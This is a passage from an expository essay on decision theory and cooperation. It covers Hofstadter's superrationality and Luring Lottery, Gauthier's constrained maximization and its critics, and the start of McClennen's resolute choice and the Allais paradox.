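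Hofstadter had hoped everyone would cooperate, but he thought some of those who did had the wrong reasons. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would feel better about earning $3 by cooperating than $10 by defecting. Charles Brenner did not want an international journal to record him as a defector. Chris Morgan tossed a coin. None of them had concluded that reason required cooperation. Dennett and Brenner also cared about something besides the money, so by their own values they may not have been in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

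The experiment was not a very good test of Hofstadter's theory, because his letter described the players as bright but did not say they were all perfectly rational. He later drafted a paragraph telling players to ignore guilt and morality and rely on reasoning alone, including reasoning about the others' reasoning. He showed it to readers of his column, but the friends who had played never saw it before choosing.

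### 507 divided by 13

Hofstadter's argument begins with ordinary statistics. When about a third of his friends had answered, five had chosen to defect and two to cooperate, which suggested a final result of about fourteen to six. That projection doesn't imply that the first seven influenced the rest. Similarly, two counties on opposite sides of the United States may vote alike for years because their voters are similar and face similar pressures. A schoolgirl in one county and a schoolboy in the other will both get 39 if they divide 507 by 13 correctly.

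Hofstadter then asked what a player can infer from her own choice about everyone else's. If reasoning determines what to do, it must lead every ideal reasoner to the same answer, since otherwise the validity of an argument would be a matter of taste. So they will all play C and get $57 each, or all play D and get $19 each, and each should therefore play C. He thought the word "choose" made this sound like magic, and noted that children don't choose what 507 divided by 13 is. He thought a player should instead say that if reasoning leads her to C, it will lead everyone else there too.

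The argument is supposed to work even if the other players' answers are already in sealed envelopes. Suppose the envelopes contain answers to the division problem, and you have written 49 but check your work and correct it to 39. You would now think that the envelopes had contained 39 all along. Hofstadter held that a player who moves from D to C on reflection should revise her opinion of the envelopes in the same way. One-boxers reason similarly about the opaque box in Newcomb's problem.

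In another of Hofstadter's examples, you and Jane have almost identical taste in music, and two concerts fall on the same night. You want to hear concert A and have Jane go to B and tell you about it. Her report would be valuable because she shares your taste, but for the same reason she will go to A. Hofstadter thought a defector makes a similar mistake by hoping that people who think exactly as he does will choose differently.

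Rationality alone is not quite enough for this. Each player must also rely on the others being rational, on their relying on everyone to be rational, and so on. Hofstadter called such reasoners *superrational*. The definition is recursive, because being superrational partly means taking into account that the others are superrational too. He thought they could avoid an endless regress by noticing that their situation is symmetric and asking which move would be better for each of them if everyone made it.

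The comparison with arithmetic supports only part of the argument. The schoolgirl may know that the boy will get the same answer, but she doesn't use this fact to work out that the answer is 39, and she doesn't ask which answer she would like both of them to get. Hofstadter's player does both. If a problem has a single right answer, ideal reasoners will all make the same choice, but they would also do so if they all defected.

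Hofstadter himself said that a player should be equally confident of a match whether she plays C or D. In a postscript, he wondered whether his belief in superrationality was like believing the sentence "This sentence is true", which one can just as consistently believe to be false. He suggested that existing logic may be unable to decide the one-shot dilemma, and that societies that accept cooperation as an extra axiom may outlive those that don't. Their survival would show that the axiom is useful to a society, but not that it is true. MacIntosh made a similar objection to Gauthier's defence of retaliation.

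The logician Raymond Smullyan told Hofstadter that he would defect even against his twin or his clone, though he wavered about his mirror image.

### Letting dice decide

Chris Morgan's coin raises the question of whether superrational players might do better by choosing at random. Suppose that two players each cooperate with probability p. They both cooperate with probability p² and both defect with probability (1 − p)². A given player is the only defector with probability p(1 − p), and the only cooperator with the same probability. Each can therefore expect

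3p² + 5p(1 − p) + 0 × p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 3p − p².

The slope of this expression is 3 − 2p, which is positive for every p from 0 to 1, so the payoff is highest at p = 1, where it is 3. If both players toss a coin, each expects 2.25. Having twenty players doesn't change the best value of p, because each player plays the same game nineteen times.

However, superrational players do not cooperate with certainty in every game. If the payoff for defecting against a cooperator were 10 instead of 5, the formula would become 1 + 8p − 6p², which is highest at p = 2/3. Each player would then expect about 3.67, more than the 3 they would get by always cooperating. Hofstadter recommends the policy that would be best for each player if everyone followed it, and in some games that policy includes defecting some of the time.

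Randomness is essential in Hofstadter's Platonia dilemma. An eccentric trillionaire writes to twenty leading rational thinkers and offers a billion dollars to anyone who sends him a telegram within 48 hours, provided that nobody else sends one. The recipients don't know who the others are, and the winner may not share the money. Nobody wins if everyone sends a telegram or if nobody does, so superrational players, who all make the same choice, can't win without randomizing.

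Hofstadter's solution was for each player to roll a die and send a telegram only if a particular face comes up. With N players who each send with probability p, the chance of exactly one telegram is Np(1 − p)^(N − 1). This is highest at p = 1/N, so twenty players should use a twenty-sided die. The chance that one of them wins is then about 38%, and each player's own chance is a little under 2%. As N grows, the chance that somebody wins falls towards 1/e, or just under 37%.

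Hofstadter argued that a player whose roll comes up wrong shouldn't send a telegram, even though she can't win otherwise, because sending it would mean she had never really decided to abide by the die. For players with weak wills, he imagined a button that rolls the die and acts on the result at once, but he thought superrational players wouldn't need it.

His answer is too quick, because such a player can use the argument from symmetry to justify rolling again. If she reconsiders after a bad roll, she may assume that everyone else with a bad roll will reason as she does. Nobody wins if they all send telegrams, but if they all roll a second time, her chance of winning rises from zero to about 0.7%. She therefore prefers a second roll, and later perhaps a third, although extra rolls lower everyone's chances as calculated before the first roll. Players get the full benefit of the die only if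 they stick to the plan that looked best before they rolled. Symmetry alone does not remove this difficulty, which also arises in Kavka's toxin puzzle.

Hofstadter ended the June column with a real game, the Luring Lottery. Anyone could enter as many times as they liked by writing the number of entries on a postcard. The prize was $1,000,000 divided by the total number of entries. He guessed that about 10,000 people had read the column carefully enough to count as players. He calculated that each of them should have rolled a die with about 6,667 faces and sent one entry if the right face came up. This would have produced 1.5 entries on average, with a 22% chance of none and an expected prize of nearly $520,000.

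More than 2,000 postcards arrived, including 1,133 with the number 1, 33 with a million and 14 with a googolplex (1 followed by a googol of zeros). Some readers filled their cards with factorial signs or definitions from mathematical logic, and Hofstadter could not tell who had submitted the largest number. The prize was effectively zero. Many people who had asked for one entry congratulated themselves on cooperating, but he disagreed. If those 1,133 had been the only entrants, the prize would have been about $883. He thought the real cooperators were the readers who had worked out how many faces the die should have and rolled it. Most of them would have lost and entered nothing. A few wrote to tell him they had done this.

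### If the others are only similar

Hofstadter's September column extended his argument well beyond ideal reasoners. He argued that we are all more typical than we like to think, so we can treat our own choices as a sample of everyone else's. He applied this to voting, saving water in a drought and, in the postscript, turning down the thermostat during a gas shortage. But people in these cases are not solving a problem with one right answer, and their choices match only some of the time.

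A follower of EDT cooperates if the other player is likely enough to make the same move, and Marinoff derives the general condition. If x is the probability that the other player makes the same move, cooperation has the higher expected payoff when the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection, divided by the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs, is greater than 1/x − 1. With Hofstadter's payoffs the fraction is 2/5, which gives the threshold of 5/7 found earlier. In every Prisoner's Dilemma the threshold is above one half.

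Treating yourself as a sample of one is not enough to reach 5/7. Suppose you start by considering every proportion of cooperators from 0 to 100% equally likely. Deciding to cooperate should then raise your estimate of the proportion to 2/3, and deciding to defect should lower it to 1/3. Either way, a stranger has a 2/3 chance of matching you, so cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth about 2.33. Your own choice changes the estimate even less when you have information about other people. After Hofstadter's first seven replies, the same method gives an estimate of 40% cooperators if you cooperate and 30% if you defect, which makes cooperating worth 1.2 and defecting worth 2.2.

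The argument works better if some of the other players do reason as you do. Let m be the probability that another player mirrors your reasoning exactly, and suppose that everyone else cooperates 30% of the time, as Hofstadter's friends did, whatever you do. Cooperating is then worth 3m + 0.9(1 − m), and defecting is worth m + 2.2(1 − m), so EDT favours cooperation if m is above about 39%. This is a fairly modest requirement, but the other player must share your reasoning and not just your choice. Two people who both defect, one from dominance and the other from spite, don't meet it.

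In Hofstadter's experiment, m seems to have been close to zero, because none of the friends he quotes followed his argument to the end. A superrational player who joined them and knew this should have defected. Hofstadter could probably accept that, since he defined superrational thinkers as members of a group of such thinkers. He also admitted he had been sure the Luring Lottery posed no risk to the magazine, so he can't have expected many readers to be superrational.

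Experiments with real twins don't settle the matter either. Twins are more likely than strangers to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nobody seems to have suggested the argument from symmetry as the reason. Twins may just care more about each other.

### Wolf's dilemma and reverberant doubt

Bob Wolf, a mathematician who specialized in logic, told Hofstadter that the one-shot dilemma was a paradox with no rational solution, and that he would therefore defect. Hofstadter asked how Wolf could say "therefore" after denying that there was a solution. Wolf could reasonably have answered that the dominance argument doesn't depend on predicting the other players' moves, but Hofstadter doesn't report that he did.

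Pressed further, Wolf invented a different game. Twenty people from your high-school class sit in separate cubicles, each facing a button. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000. Otherwise, those who push get $100 and the rest get nothing. Hofstadter said at once that he wouldn't push, but Wolf said he would, even if the other players were all logicians.

Pushing doesn't dominate in this game, because a player who is sure that the others will hold back does best by holding back too. A merely rational player can therefore cooperate without any argument from symmetry, and the only reason to push is fear that somebody else will. Hofstadter described how that fear might grow. You suspect that one of the twenty may waver slightly, and this makes you waver. You then realize that if you are wavering, the others probably are too. It now seems likely that somebody will push, so you are better off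 pushing, and everybody else can see this too. He called this process *reverberant doubt*, and thought that very clever people might fall into it faster than slow ones.

The arithmetic shows how little doubt it takes. If each of the other nineteen independently has some chance of pushing, the expected payoff for holding back is as follows:

| Chance that each other player pushes | Expected payoff for holding back |
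|---|---|
| 1% | $826 |
| 5% | $377 |
| 10% | $135 |
| 12% | $88 |
| 20% | $14 |

Pushing becomes the better choice once the chance is above about 11.4%. Below that, a player who does the calculation should hold back and expect others who do it to hold back too, so a very small doubt need not grow. But a group that starts a little above the threshold may well end with everyone pushing. This result depends heavily on the requirement of unanimity. In a grimmer version without that requirement, Hofstadter supposed that those who push have a 10% chance of dying, and that if N people hold back, each of them dies with probability 1/N². Holding back is then safer as long as at least three others do the same, so a few waverers do little harm.

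Doubt damages cooperation more in the Prisoner's Dilemma than in Wolf's game. In Wolf's game, a player who is sure that the others won't push has no motive to push herself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, being certain that the others will cooperate, for reasons unconnected with hers, gives her no less reason to defect. To have a reason to cooperate, she must believe that their reasoning mirrors hers, and every sign that they are thinking differently weakens that belief.

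Hofstadter never said how strong the resemblance has to be, or how to recognize it. In an entry on superrationality for the Alignment Forum, a website for AI-safety researchers, Abram Demski and other contributors note that he published examples but no full theory. They infer from the examples that a player in a symmetric game should reason as if they controlled the other player's policy. Yudkowsky, who shared the intuition, later tried to reclaim the word "rational" for it. Hofstadter's rule depends on everyone facing the same options and payoffs. If one player would get $3 from mutual cooperation and the other $4, they no longer face exactly the same problem, and his columns don't say how to decide whether they should still expect to reach the same answer.

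## Gauthier's constrained maximization, 1975 to 2013

Hofstadter's players cooperate because they expect each other to reason in exactly the same way, but he never explained how they could know this. The philosopher David Gauthier required only that players be fairly good at telling who is disposed to cooperate, and he calculated how good they need to be. He first argued for the idea in a 1975 article, *Reason and Maximization*, and set out the full theory in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He was still revising it in 2013.

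### Why keep an agreement?

Gauthier wanted to defend the traditional view that morality is a rational, impartial constraint on the pursuit of self-interest. Social scientists usually take rationality to mean maximizing one's own utility, so a rational constraint on maximizing sounds like a contradiction. Gauthier began with cases like the Prisoner's Dilemma, where everyone does worse if each person maximizes directly. He thought of moral rules as rules that rational people would agree on to avoid such results.

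The agreement also has to be fair. Gauthier measured a bargainer's concession as the share of their best possible gain that they give up. His principle of *minimax relative concession* selects the outcome that makes the largest concession as small as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, the players' positions are identical, and the principle selects mutual cooperation.

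Explaining why anyone should keep the agreement is harder. Thomas Hobbes imagined a character, the Foole, who sees why it is rational to make agreements but not why he should keep one when breaking it would benefit him more. Robert Frank could have answered that guilt makes cheating unpleasant. Gauthier expected moral education to instil such guilt, but he didn't want his argument to depend on it. MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, quotes him as writing that "we have not appealed to any affective disposition". His argument is meant to work even for people who don't care about each other at all.

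Kavka's *Rationality Triumphant* credits Gauthier with the most ambitious aims of any major contractarian (a philosopher who bases morality or justice on an agreement). Gauthier was trying to derive a timeless account of morality as a whole from the theory of rational choice. John Rawls, the best-known contractarian, had made clear that he was not trying to do this even for justice.

### Straight and constrained maximizers

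A *straight maximizer* always picks the act with the highest expected utility, given what others do, and so always defects in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. A *constrained maximizer* is disposed to cooperate with others it believes share that disposition, and to defect otherwise.

Under Gauthier's rule, a constrained maximizer can cooperate without being certain that the other player will. She cooperates if she expects to get more that way than if everyone pursued their own interests separately. Suppose mutual cooperation is worth 3 to each player, mutual defection is worth 1, and when only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. If she thinks the other player will cooperate with probability c, she expects 3c from cooperating, so she cooperates if c is above 1/3. A straight maximizer would defect even if c were 1, because defecting would get him 5 instead of 3.

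Which disposition is more useful depends on whether other people can detect it. If they cooperate with probability P regardless of my disposition, and I know what they will do, I can expect 5P + (1 − P) as a straight maximizer but only 3P + (1 − P) as a constrained maximizer. But if everyone's disposition is transparent, constrained maximizers will cooperate only with each other. A straight maximizer then always gets 1, while a constrained maximizer gets 3 with another constrained maximizer and 1 with anyone else.

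This argument for *becoming* a constrained maximizer is consistent with CDT, which also recommends becoming a one-boxer before the predictor's scan. Gauthier then went further, as he had with deterrence, and made the controversial claim that cooperating is itself rational because it expresses the most useful disposition, even though defecting at that moment would give the agent more utility.

### How well people must read each other

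In 1975 Gauthier thought it was enough that constrained maximizers had some chance of making and keeping agreements and straight maximizers had none. Joseph Heath's *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (1996) points out that this is a mistake, because the chance must be large enough to outweigh constrained maximizers' losses when others cheat them. In 1986 Gauthier took these losses into account. He assumed that people are *translucent*, meaning that others can detect their dispositions better than chance but not with certainty.

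Gauthier set the payoff for defecting against a cooperator at 1 and the payoff for cooperating with a defector at 0. Mutual cooperation is worth u'' and mutual defection is worth less, u'. People meet in random pairs, and a share r of them are constrained maximizers. Two constrained maximizers recognize each other and cooperate with probability p. When a constrained maximizer meets a straight maximizer, she mistakes him for a cooperator with probability q, and he exploits her. In all other cases both defect.

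A constrained maximizer can therefore expect

r[pu'' + (1 − p)u'] + (1 − r)(1 − q)u' = u' + rp(u'' − u') − (1 − r)qu'.

A straight maximizer can expect

r[q + (1 − q)u'] + (1 − r)u' = u' + rq(1 − u').

Both would get u' if nobody ever cooperated. Constraint pays if rp(u'' − u') is greater than rq(1 − u') + (1 − r)qu'. Dividing by rq(u'' − u') gives Gauthier's condition:

p/q > (1 − u')/(u'' − u') + (1 − r)u'/[r(u'' − u')].

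The first term on the right compares what a player gains by exploiting someone with what both gain by cooperating. The second reflects what constrained maximizers lose when straight maximizers exploit them, and it grows as constrained maximizers become rarer.

Suppose u'' is 2/3, u' is 1/3 and half the population are constrained maximizers. The first term is then 2 and the second is 1, so p must be more than three times q. The table also gives results for the payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, which become 0.6, 0, 1 and 0.2 on Gauthier's scale.

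| Share of constrained maximizers | Required p/q if u'' = 2/3 and u' = 1/3 | Required p/q with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 3 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 11 | 6.5 |
| 1% | 101 | 51.5 |

If people couldn't read each other at all, a constrained maximizer would have to treat everyone alike. Cooperating with everyone would make p and q both 1, so p/q would also be 1. That is never enough, because the first term is always greater than 1.

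The condition also implies a tipping point. If u'' is 2/3, u' is 1/3, p is 0.8 and q is 0.2, constrained maximizers do better than straightforward maximizers only when they make up more than a third of the population. If people gradually switch to whichever disposition is doing better, constrained maximizers will take over from any starting share above one third and die out from any share below it. In Frank's model, by contrast, the population settles at a mixture.

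The probabilities p and q are not independent, because both depend on how well constrained maximizers judge character. If each of them judges any partner correctly with probability a, two of them recognize each other with probability a², and a straight maximizer fools a constrained maximizer with probability 1 − a. In an evenly divided population with the payoffs 2/3 and 1/3, a must be above about 79% for constrained maximization to have the higher expected payoff.

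Gauthier's formula leaves out cases where one constrained maximizer recognizes another and cooperates, but the other misjudges her and defects. Franssen (1994) improved the argument in *Constrained maximization reconsidered* by including this accidental exploitation. With the payoffs used here, including it lowers the accuracy constrained maximizers need from 79% to 75%, because the exploiter and the victim get a total of 1, while two defectors would get only 2/3.

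Other assumptions are harder to repair. Heath observes that each player must be able to detect dispositions and must know how well everyone else can detect them. Franssen objects that the argument applies only to a single rational actor entering a population that follows fixed rules. Sobel (1993), in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, makes the related point that Gauthier has each person choose a disposition while taking everyone else's as given, even though other people's dispositions might depend on that choice.

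Sobel also shows that transparency doesn't always favour constraint when there are more than two players. In his example, Row and Column are constrained maximizers and Level is a straight maximizer. Row and Column each get 3 if they cooperate while Level defects, but only 2 if all three defect, so under Gauthier's rule they cooperate even though they can see that Level is defecting. Level benefits from their cooperation without contributing, and would lose by becoming a constrained maximizer. Row and Column could instead refuse to cooperate unless everyone did. That would give Level a reason to cooperate, but if Level still defected, Row and Column would each get 2 instead of 3.

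### Dying for a coconut

Parfit's man who burns his manuscripts was one counterexample to the inference that an act is rational because it comes from a useful disposition. Parfit devised another counterexample, about threats, and used it to test several versions of Gauthier's view.

Suppose two people are on a desert island, and neither can hide their dispositions. One becomes a threat-fulfiller and tries to enslave the other by threatening to explode a bomb. The other becomes a threat-ignorer, which is the only way to stay free. Then, in a momentary lapse, the threat-fulfiller demands a coconut and threatens to blow them both up. By Gauthier's original standard, the threat-ignorer should refuse and die, because they had good reason to acquire the disposition. Gauthier accepted this conclusion ("We are unmoved") in *Morals by Agreement*.

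Gauthier later added that the agent must still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition was good for their life as a whole. The threat-ignorer no longer believes this, and so may hand over the coconut. Parfit then changed the story so that ignoring threats has already saved this person's life once, and rescuers have just landed on the beach. Acquiring the disposition was still good on the whole, so the revised view again requires the threat-ignorer to die.

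Gauthier could say instead that it is rational to act on a disposition only while having it is useful. This handles the coconut example but no longer supports keeping promises, because once the other side has done its part, it would often be best to stop being trustworthy just long enough to cheat.

Another of Parfit's objections comes from the philosopher Shelly Kagan. Gauthier had started from the standard theory, on which an act is rational if it is best for the agent, and argued that by this standard it is rational to adopt his own theory instead. But if the standard theory is true, Gauthier's must be false, since the two contradict each other. If the standard theory is false, an argument that relies on it can't support Gauthier's. Gauthier also accepted that a demon might reward people for false beliefs about rationality, so he couldn't say that a belief about rationality is true because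 it is useful.

Gauthier's best reply is that a theory of rationality should begin with the rational person. Darwall (1986), in *Rational Agent, Rational Act*, defends a version of this approach. Under what he calls the *Inheritance Principle*, if someone's dispositions to choose are rational, so are the choices that express them. Parfit starts from an aim, that one's life go well, and applies it separately to acts and to dispositions, so he has no reason to expect the two results to match. But if rational conduct is by definition what an ideally rational person would do, the Inheritance Principle is hard to deny. Darwall compares this with Kant's ethics, which begins with the good will and works towards a theory of right action.

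But Gauthier also identifies the ideal person's dispositions by how useful they are, which Darwall recognizes as a problem. That appeal to usefulness made maximizing attractive in the first place, and it seems to apply to acts as much as to dispositions.

### Pretending to be constrained

Parfit had also objected that it would be even better to *seem* trustworthy and cheat whenever it paid. Gauthier replied that people are too translucent to get away with this. In his model, a good pretender is a straight maximizer with an unusually high q. If the population is evenly divided between constrained and straight maximizers, u'' is 2/3, u' is 1/3, p is 0.8 and q is normally 0.2, then constrained maximizers expect about 0.43 and ordinary straight maximizers 0.40. A single pretender who can fool constrained maximizers more than 30% of the time does better than either.

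Gauthier noted that constrained maximizers have good reason to get better at spotting pretenders. But pretenders have just as good a reason to get better at deceiving them, and the argument gives someone who is already a gifted liar no reason to become honest.

Gauthier later stopped claiming that people could not deceive each other. He suggested instead that the benefits of being able to promise sincerely would probably outweigh the losses from keeping promises one could have got away with breaking. Parfit asked what these benefits could be, apart from peace of mind, if insincere promises worked just as well. By 1994, Gauthier had limited his argument to situations in which the agent expects to do better by being sincere, which he thought were common enough to matter. They probably are, but the argument gives the Foole no reason not to cheat in other situations.

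### Two constrained maximizers waiting for each other

Suppose each of two players will cooperate if and only if the other does. Both conditions are met if both players cooperate, but also if both defect. Holly Smith argued in *Deriving Morality from Rationality* (1991) that Gauthier had not shown that constrained maximizers would cooperate even with each other. The same difficulty arises under the rule Sobel discusses, because two constrained maximizers who expect each other to defect will both defect, and their expectations will be correct.

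The difficulty would disappear if each player responded to the other's disposition instead of the other's act. But a constrained maximizer is disposed to cooperate with those who share that disposition, so checking whether someone has it might mean checking how they would check you. Peter Danielson, a philosopher who wrote his players as computer programs, replied that the problem can be solved if one specifies exactly how the players test each other.

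Gauthier had another possible answer in his 1975 paper *Coordination*, where he proposed that if one equilibrium is better for everyone than all the others, each player should do their part in it. Under this principle, the two constrained maximizers would cooperate. Sugden examines the paper in detail in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*.

Sugden doubts that the principle follows from individual maximizing. In his example, one footballer can pass left or right, and a team-mate must run left or right to meet the ball. They have a 10% chance of scoring if both choose left, an 11% chance if both choose right, and no chance otherwise. Right seems the obvious choice, but a player who asks only "What should *I* do?" has a reason to choose it only if the other player will, and the other player is in the same position. If they ask "What should *we* do?", they have a reason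 to choose right. Sugden thinks constrained maximizers are best understood as asking the second question, an approach he calls *team reasoning*.

### What does a constrained maximizer want?

MacIntosh found two incompatible accounts of constrained maximization in *Morals by Agreement*. In one, the disposition is a permanent psychological mechanism, like a strong habit or a compulsion planted by hypnosis, that makes people cooperate when they would prefer to defect. In the other, becoming a constrained maximizer means acquiring a new preference for cooperating with others who have the same preference.

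The mechanism explains the constraint, but it makes cooperation look neither voluntary nor rational. If the players move in turn, the second would do best to drop the disposition as soon as the first has cooperated. Others will trust the disposition only if it is permanent, so a player has good reason to want a permanent one. But in MacIntosh's view, acquiring one only means having "rationally causally configured oneself to behave irrationally".

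The new preference makes cooperation voluntary and rational, but a player who has it is no longer constraining her maximization. With the payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, a player who values cooperating with someone like herself at more than 2 extra points would rather cooperate for 3 than defect for 5. She is maximizing as straightforwardly as anyone else. MacIntosh thought this was the better account and tried to rebuild Gauthier's theory on it. His version is close to Frank's account of guilt, except that people choose the preference because it is useful.

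Sugden's interpretation of payoffs may solve this problem. He takes them to measure what players prefer when they choose with no other rational player involved. Payoffs in this sense don't determine by definition what someone does in a game, so a constrained maximizer could prefer the outcome worth 5 and still voluntarily do her part in the joint plan. Sugden uses this interpretation to answer the game theorist Ken Binmore, who thought Gauthier's theory was inconsistent with the logic of game theory.

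### From dispositions to plans

In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier moved his argument from an agent's dispositions to how the agent deliberates. A farmer whose neighbour has helped her keeps her promise to help in return because she judges that promising and then helping was the best plan she could have chosen. Promising and then cheating would have left her better off, but she couldn't have planned it, because someone who intends to cheat cannot sincerely promise. The theory doesn't require a mechanism that forces her to help or a preference for cooperating.

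Gauthier argued that a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes one's life go best, including through the benefits of being able to make promises that others will believe. An act is then rational if rational deliberation supports it. He considered an opponent who agrees that such deliberation is useful but thinks the resulting acts are irrational. This opponent treats an act's success like a belief's truth, as a standard that stays the same however useful it would be to ignore it. Gauthier rejected the comparison. He admitted that the opponent's view was consistent, but thought it a mistake to accept an account of rationality that defeats its own aim when another was available.

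Not every promise is worth keeping, so the theory needs a test for which ones are. Gauthier's example is someone who rashly promises to meet a friend tomorrow, forgetting that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview. Some promises should bind even though making them was irrational, so the test can't just be whether the promise was rational to make. Suppose I offer $100 for an object that is worth that much to me, when I should have known the owner would take $50. The offer was a mistake, but if I refused to pay whenever I had offered too much, nobody would sell to me.

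Gauthier therefore had the agent compare two expectations when the time comes to act:

- how well her life will go if she keeps her commitment;
- how well it would have gone if she had never made any such commitment.

She should keep the commitment if the first is at least as good as the second. Otherwise she should do whatever is now best for her. I should pay the $100, because I would rather have the object at that price than not have it. The man with the interview should break his promise. Hume's farmer should return the help he received.

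Under Gauthier's test, the agent in Kavka's toxin puzzle should drink the toxin, because a million dollars and a day's illness is better than neither. Gauthier thought it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin". He pointed out that it would be worth spending the night tied to a couch, with a tube ready to deliver the toxin in the morning, if this would convince the billionaire. Deciding to drink achieves the same thing with less discomfort. Kavka would agree that deciding is less unpleasant, but he doubted that a rational person *could* decide to drink. Gauthier answered that someone who deliberates as he recommends will have a reason to drink, and so can form the intention.

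However, the test makes some useful promises impossible. In another of Gauthier's examples, a farmer gets 5 without exchanging help with her neighbour. Exchanging help has an 80% chance of being worth 8 to her and a 20% chance of being worth nothing, and she will learn which only after he has helped her. The exchange is worth 6.4 to her on average, so she would like to promise to return the help whatever happens. But if she is unlucky, keeping the promise will leave her with less than the 5 she would have had without the exchange, so under the test she should break it. Her neighbour gets 9 without the exchange, 10 if she returns the help and 0 if she doesn't. A promise that she will keep only if she is lucky is worth an average of 8 to him, so he turns it down.

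Gauthier solved this by applying the test to whole policies. If the farmer often faces such cases, always keeping her promises earns her 6.4 on average instead of 5. She should then keep even the promises that turn out badly for her, so long as the policy as a whole leaves her better off than having no policy. For the same reason, a firm may retaliate against a price cut even when retaliating loses money. But no such policy could include a threat that would wipe out all the policy's benefits if carried out, so the new theory still limits nuclear deterrence.

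Parfit's altered coconut story seems to count against policies too. If the man would have died long ago without his policy of ignoring threats, the policy has been worth having even if it kills him now. Gauthier's test would again require him to refuse the coconut while rescuers are on the beach.

Gauthier concluded that no account of reasons can guarantee the best result as judged from every point in time. An agent who always follows the plan that looked best at the start will sometimes knowingly head for disaster, while one who reconsiders will be unable to make some commitments that would have helped her. He offered his own account as only a beginning.

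### The turn to Pareto-optimal choice

In *Twenty-Five On* (2013), Gauthier gave up the idea that rational agents are maximizers when they interact. He replaced constrained maximization with *Pareto optimization*. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. Neill explains in *The Gauthier Contract* (2017) that Gauthier now held that it cannot be rational for each member of a group to take less than each could get by acting together. Like constrained maximizers, Pareto optimizers cooperate only if they expect others to do the same.

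Pareto optimality alone is not enough to recommend cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It rules out mutual defection, which gives each player 1, because mutual cooperation gives each player 3. But it allows the outcome in which one player gets 5 and the other gets 0, since any change would leave the first player worse off. Gauthier therefore kept a principle of fairness, now called *maximin proportionate gain*, which maximizes the smallest share of potential gain that anyone receives. Mutual cooperation satisfies both principles.

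Gauthier's 2013 theory no longer derives cooperation from maximizing, so he doesn't have to show that an act is rational because the disposition behind it is useful. But the theory gives the Foole less reason to change his mind. In 1986 Gauthier could tell the Foole that he would get more of what he wanted by becoming a constrained maximizer. The 2013 argument works only if the Foole accepts that rational people judge their choices by what everyone could achieve together, which a straight maximizer can deny.

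It also does not remove the need for people to judge each other's intentions. Neill argues that citizens of a modern society are mostly strangers and would need shared institutions to show them who intends to cooperate.

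## McClennen's resolute choice, 1955 to 1990

Gauthier's agents have to convince other people that they will keep their agreements. Someone planning her future has a similar problem with her later self, who may no longer want what she wants now. Economists who studied this problem from the 1950s on advised people to plan around the later self. The philosopher Edward McClennen thought a rational agent could do better by choosing the best plan and simply carrying it out.

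### Strotz, Hammond and Ulysses

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether a man who has made the best possible plan for spending his money will stick to it if nothing unexpected happens. He found that a man who gives pleasures less weight the further off they are generally won't stick to his plan, unless he discounts at a constant rate, so that each extra day of delay reduces the weight by the same proportion.

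Suppose a treat is worth 6 if the man takes it tomorrow and 10 if he waits until the day after. He gives pleasures full weight today, half weight tomorrow and one-third weight the day after. Today, waiting looks better, since a third of 10 is more than half of 6. But tomorrow the early treat will be worth 6 to him and the later one only 5, so he will take the early one. If the weights were 1, 1/2 and 1/4, the early treat would look better on both days, so he would never change his mind.

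Strotz called a man who doesn't foresee that he will abandon his plan a spendthrift. In Strotz's view, a man who does foresee it has two options. He can precommit, as Strotz did when he gave up some interest to have his salary paid over twelve months instead of nine. Or he can choose the best plan among those he will actually follow. McClennen later defended a third option, which is to keep to the original plan without precommitting. Strotz had dismissed it in one sentence, saying it was irrational to obey a plan just because it used to be the best one.

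The economist Peter Hammond gave a starker example in *Changing Tastes and Coherent Dynamic Choice* (1976). A potential addict would most like to try a drug for a while and then stop. His second choice is never to start, and his last is to become addicted. But once he has started, he will prefer to continue. He can respond in three ways:

- A *naive chooser* starts on the plan that looks best and ignores the fact that he will later want to abandon it. He tries the drug and becomes addicted.
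- A *sophisticated chooser* predicts his own later choices and plans around them, paying for precommitment where he needs it. He never tries the drug.
- A *resolute chooser* adopts the best plan and carries it out without any external device to force him. He tries the drug and stops.

Strotz took his epigraph from the *Odyssey*, in which Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. A naive Ulysses would sail up to the Sirens untied, expecting to enjoy the music and move on, and would die. The Ulysses of the poem is sophisticated and has his crew tie him to the mast. A resolute Ulysses would stay at the tiller, listen and steer past.

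McClennen's resolute choice is more plausible, and easier to judge, when the agent is able to follow the plan. In these two examples, the drug and the song may overpower the will, and a man who cannot resist the Sirens needs ropes whichever theory of rationality is correct.

### An agent who pays twice

Many people would rather have $2,400 for certain than a 33/34 chance of $2,500, but would also rather have a 33% chance of $2,500 than a 34% chance of $2,400. The second pair of gambles is the first pair with every chance of winning multiplied by 0.34. The French economist Maurice Allais drew attention to preferences of this kind in 1953.

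Expected utility theory rules out this combination. Its *independence axiom* implies that if you prefer one prospect to another, you should also prefer a 34% chance of the first to a 34% chance of the second, as long as you get the same thing otherwise. Let u be the agent's utility for money, with u($0) = 0. The first preference means that u($2,400) is greater than 33/34 × u($2,500). Multiplying both sides by 0.34 shows that 0.34 × u($2,400) is greater than 0.33 × u($2,500), which contradicts the second preference. The conflict therefore can't be explained by extra money mattering less to people who already have plenty. *The Allais Paradox*, an essay on LessWrong, makes the same point using larger sums.

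To turn this into a sequence of choices, suppose a dealer will draw a ball from a jar in which 34 of the 100 balls are red. If the ball is red, a *safe ticket* pays $2,400 and a *risky ticket* has a 33/34 chance of paying $2,500. If the ball is not red, neither ticket pays anything. Before the draw, the agent prefers the risky ticket, which gives her a 33% chance of $2,500. If a red ball comes up, she will prefer the safe ticket, which is now worth $2,400 for certain.

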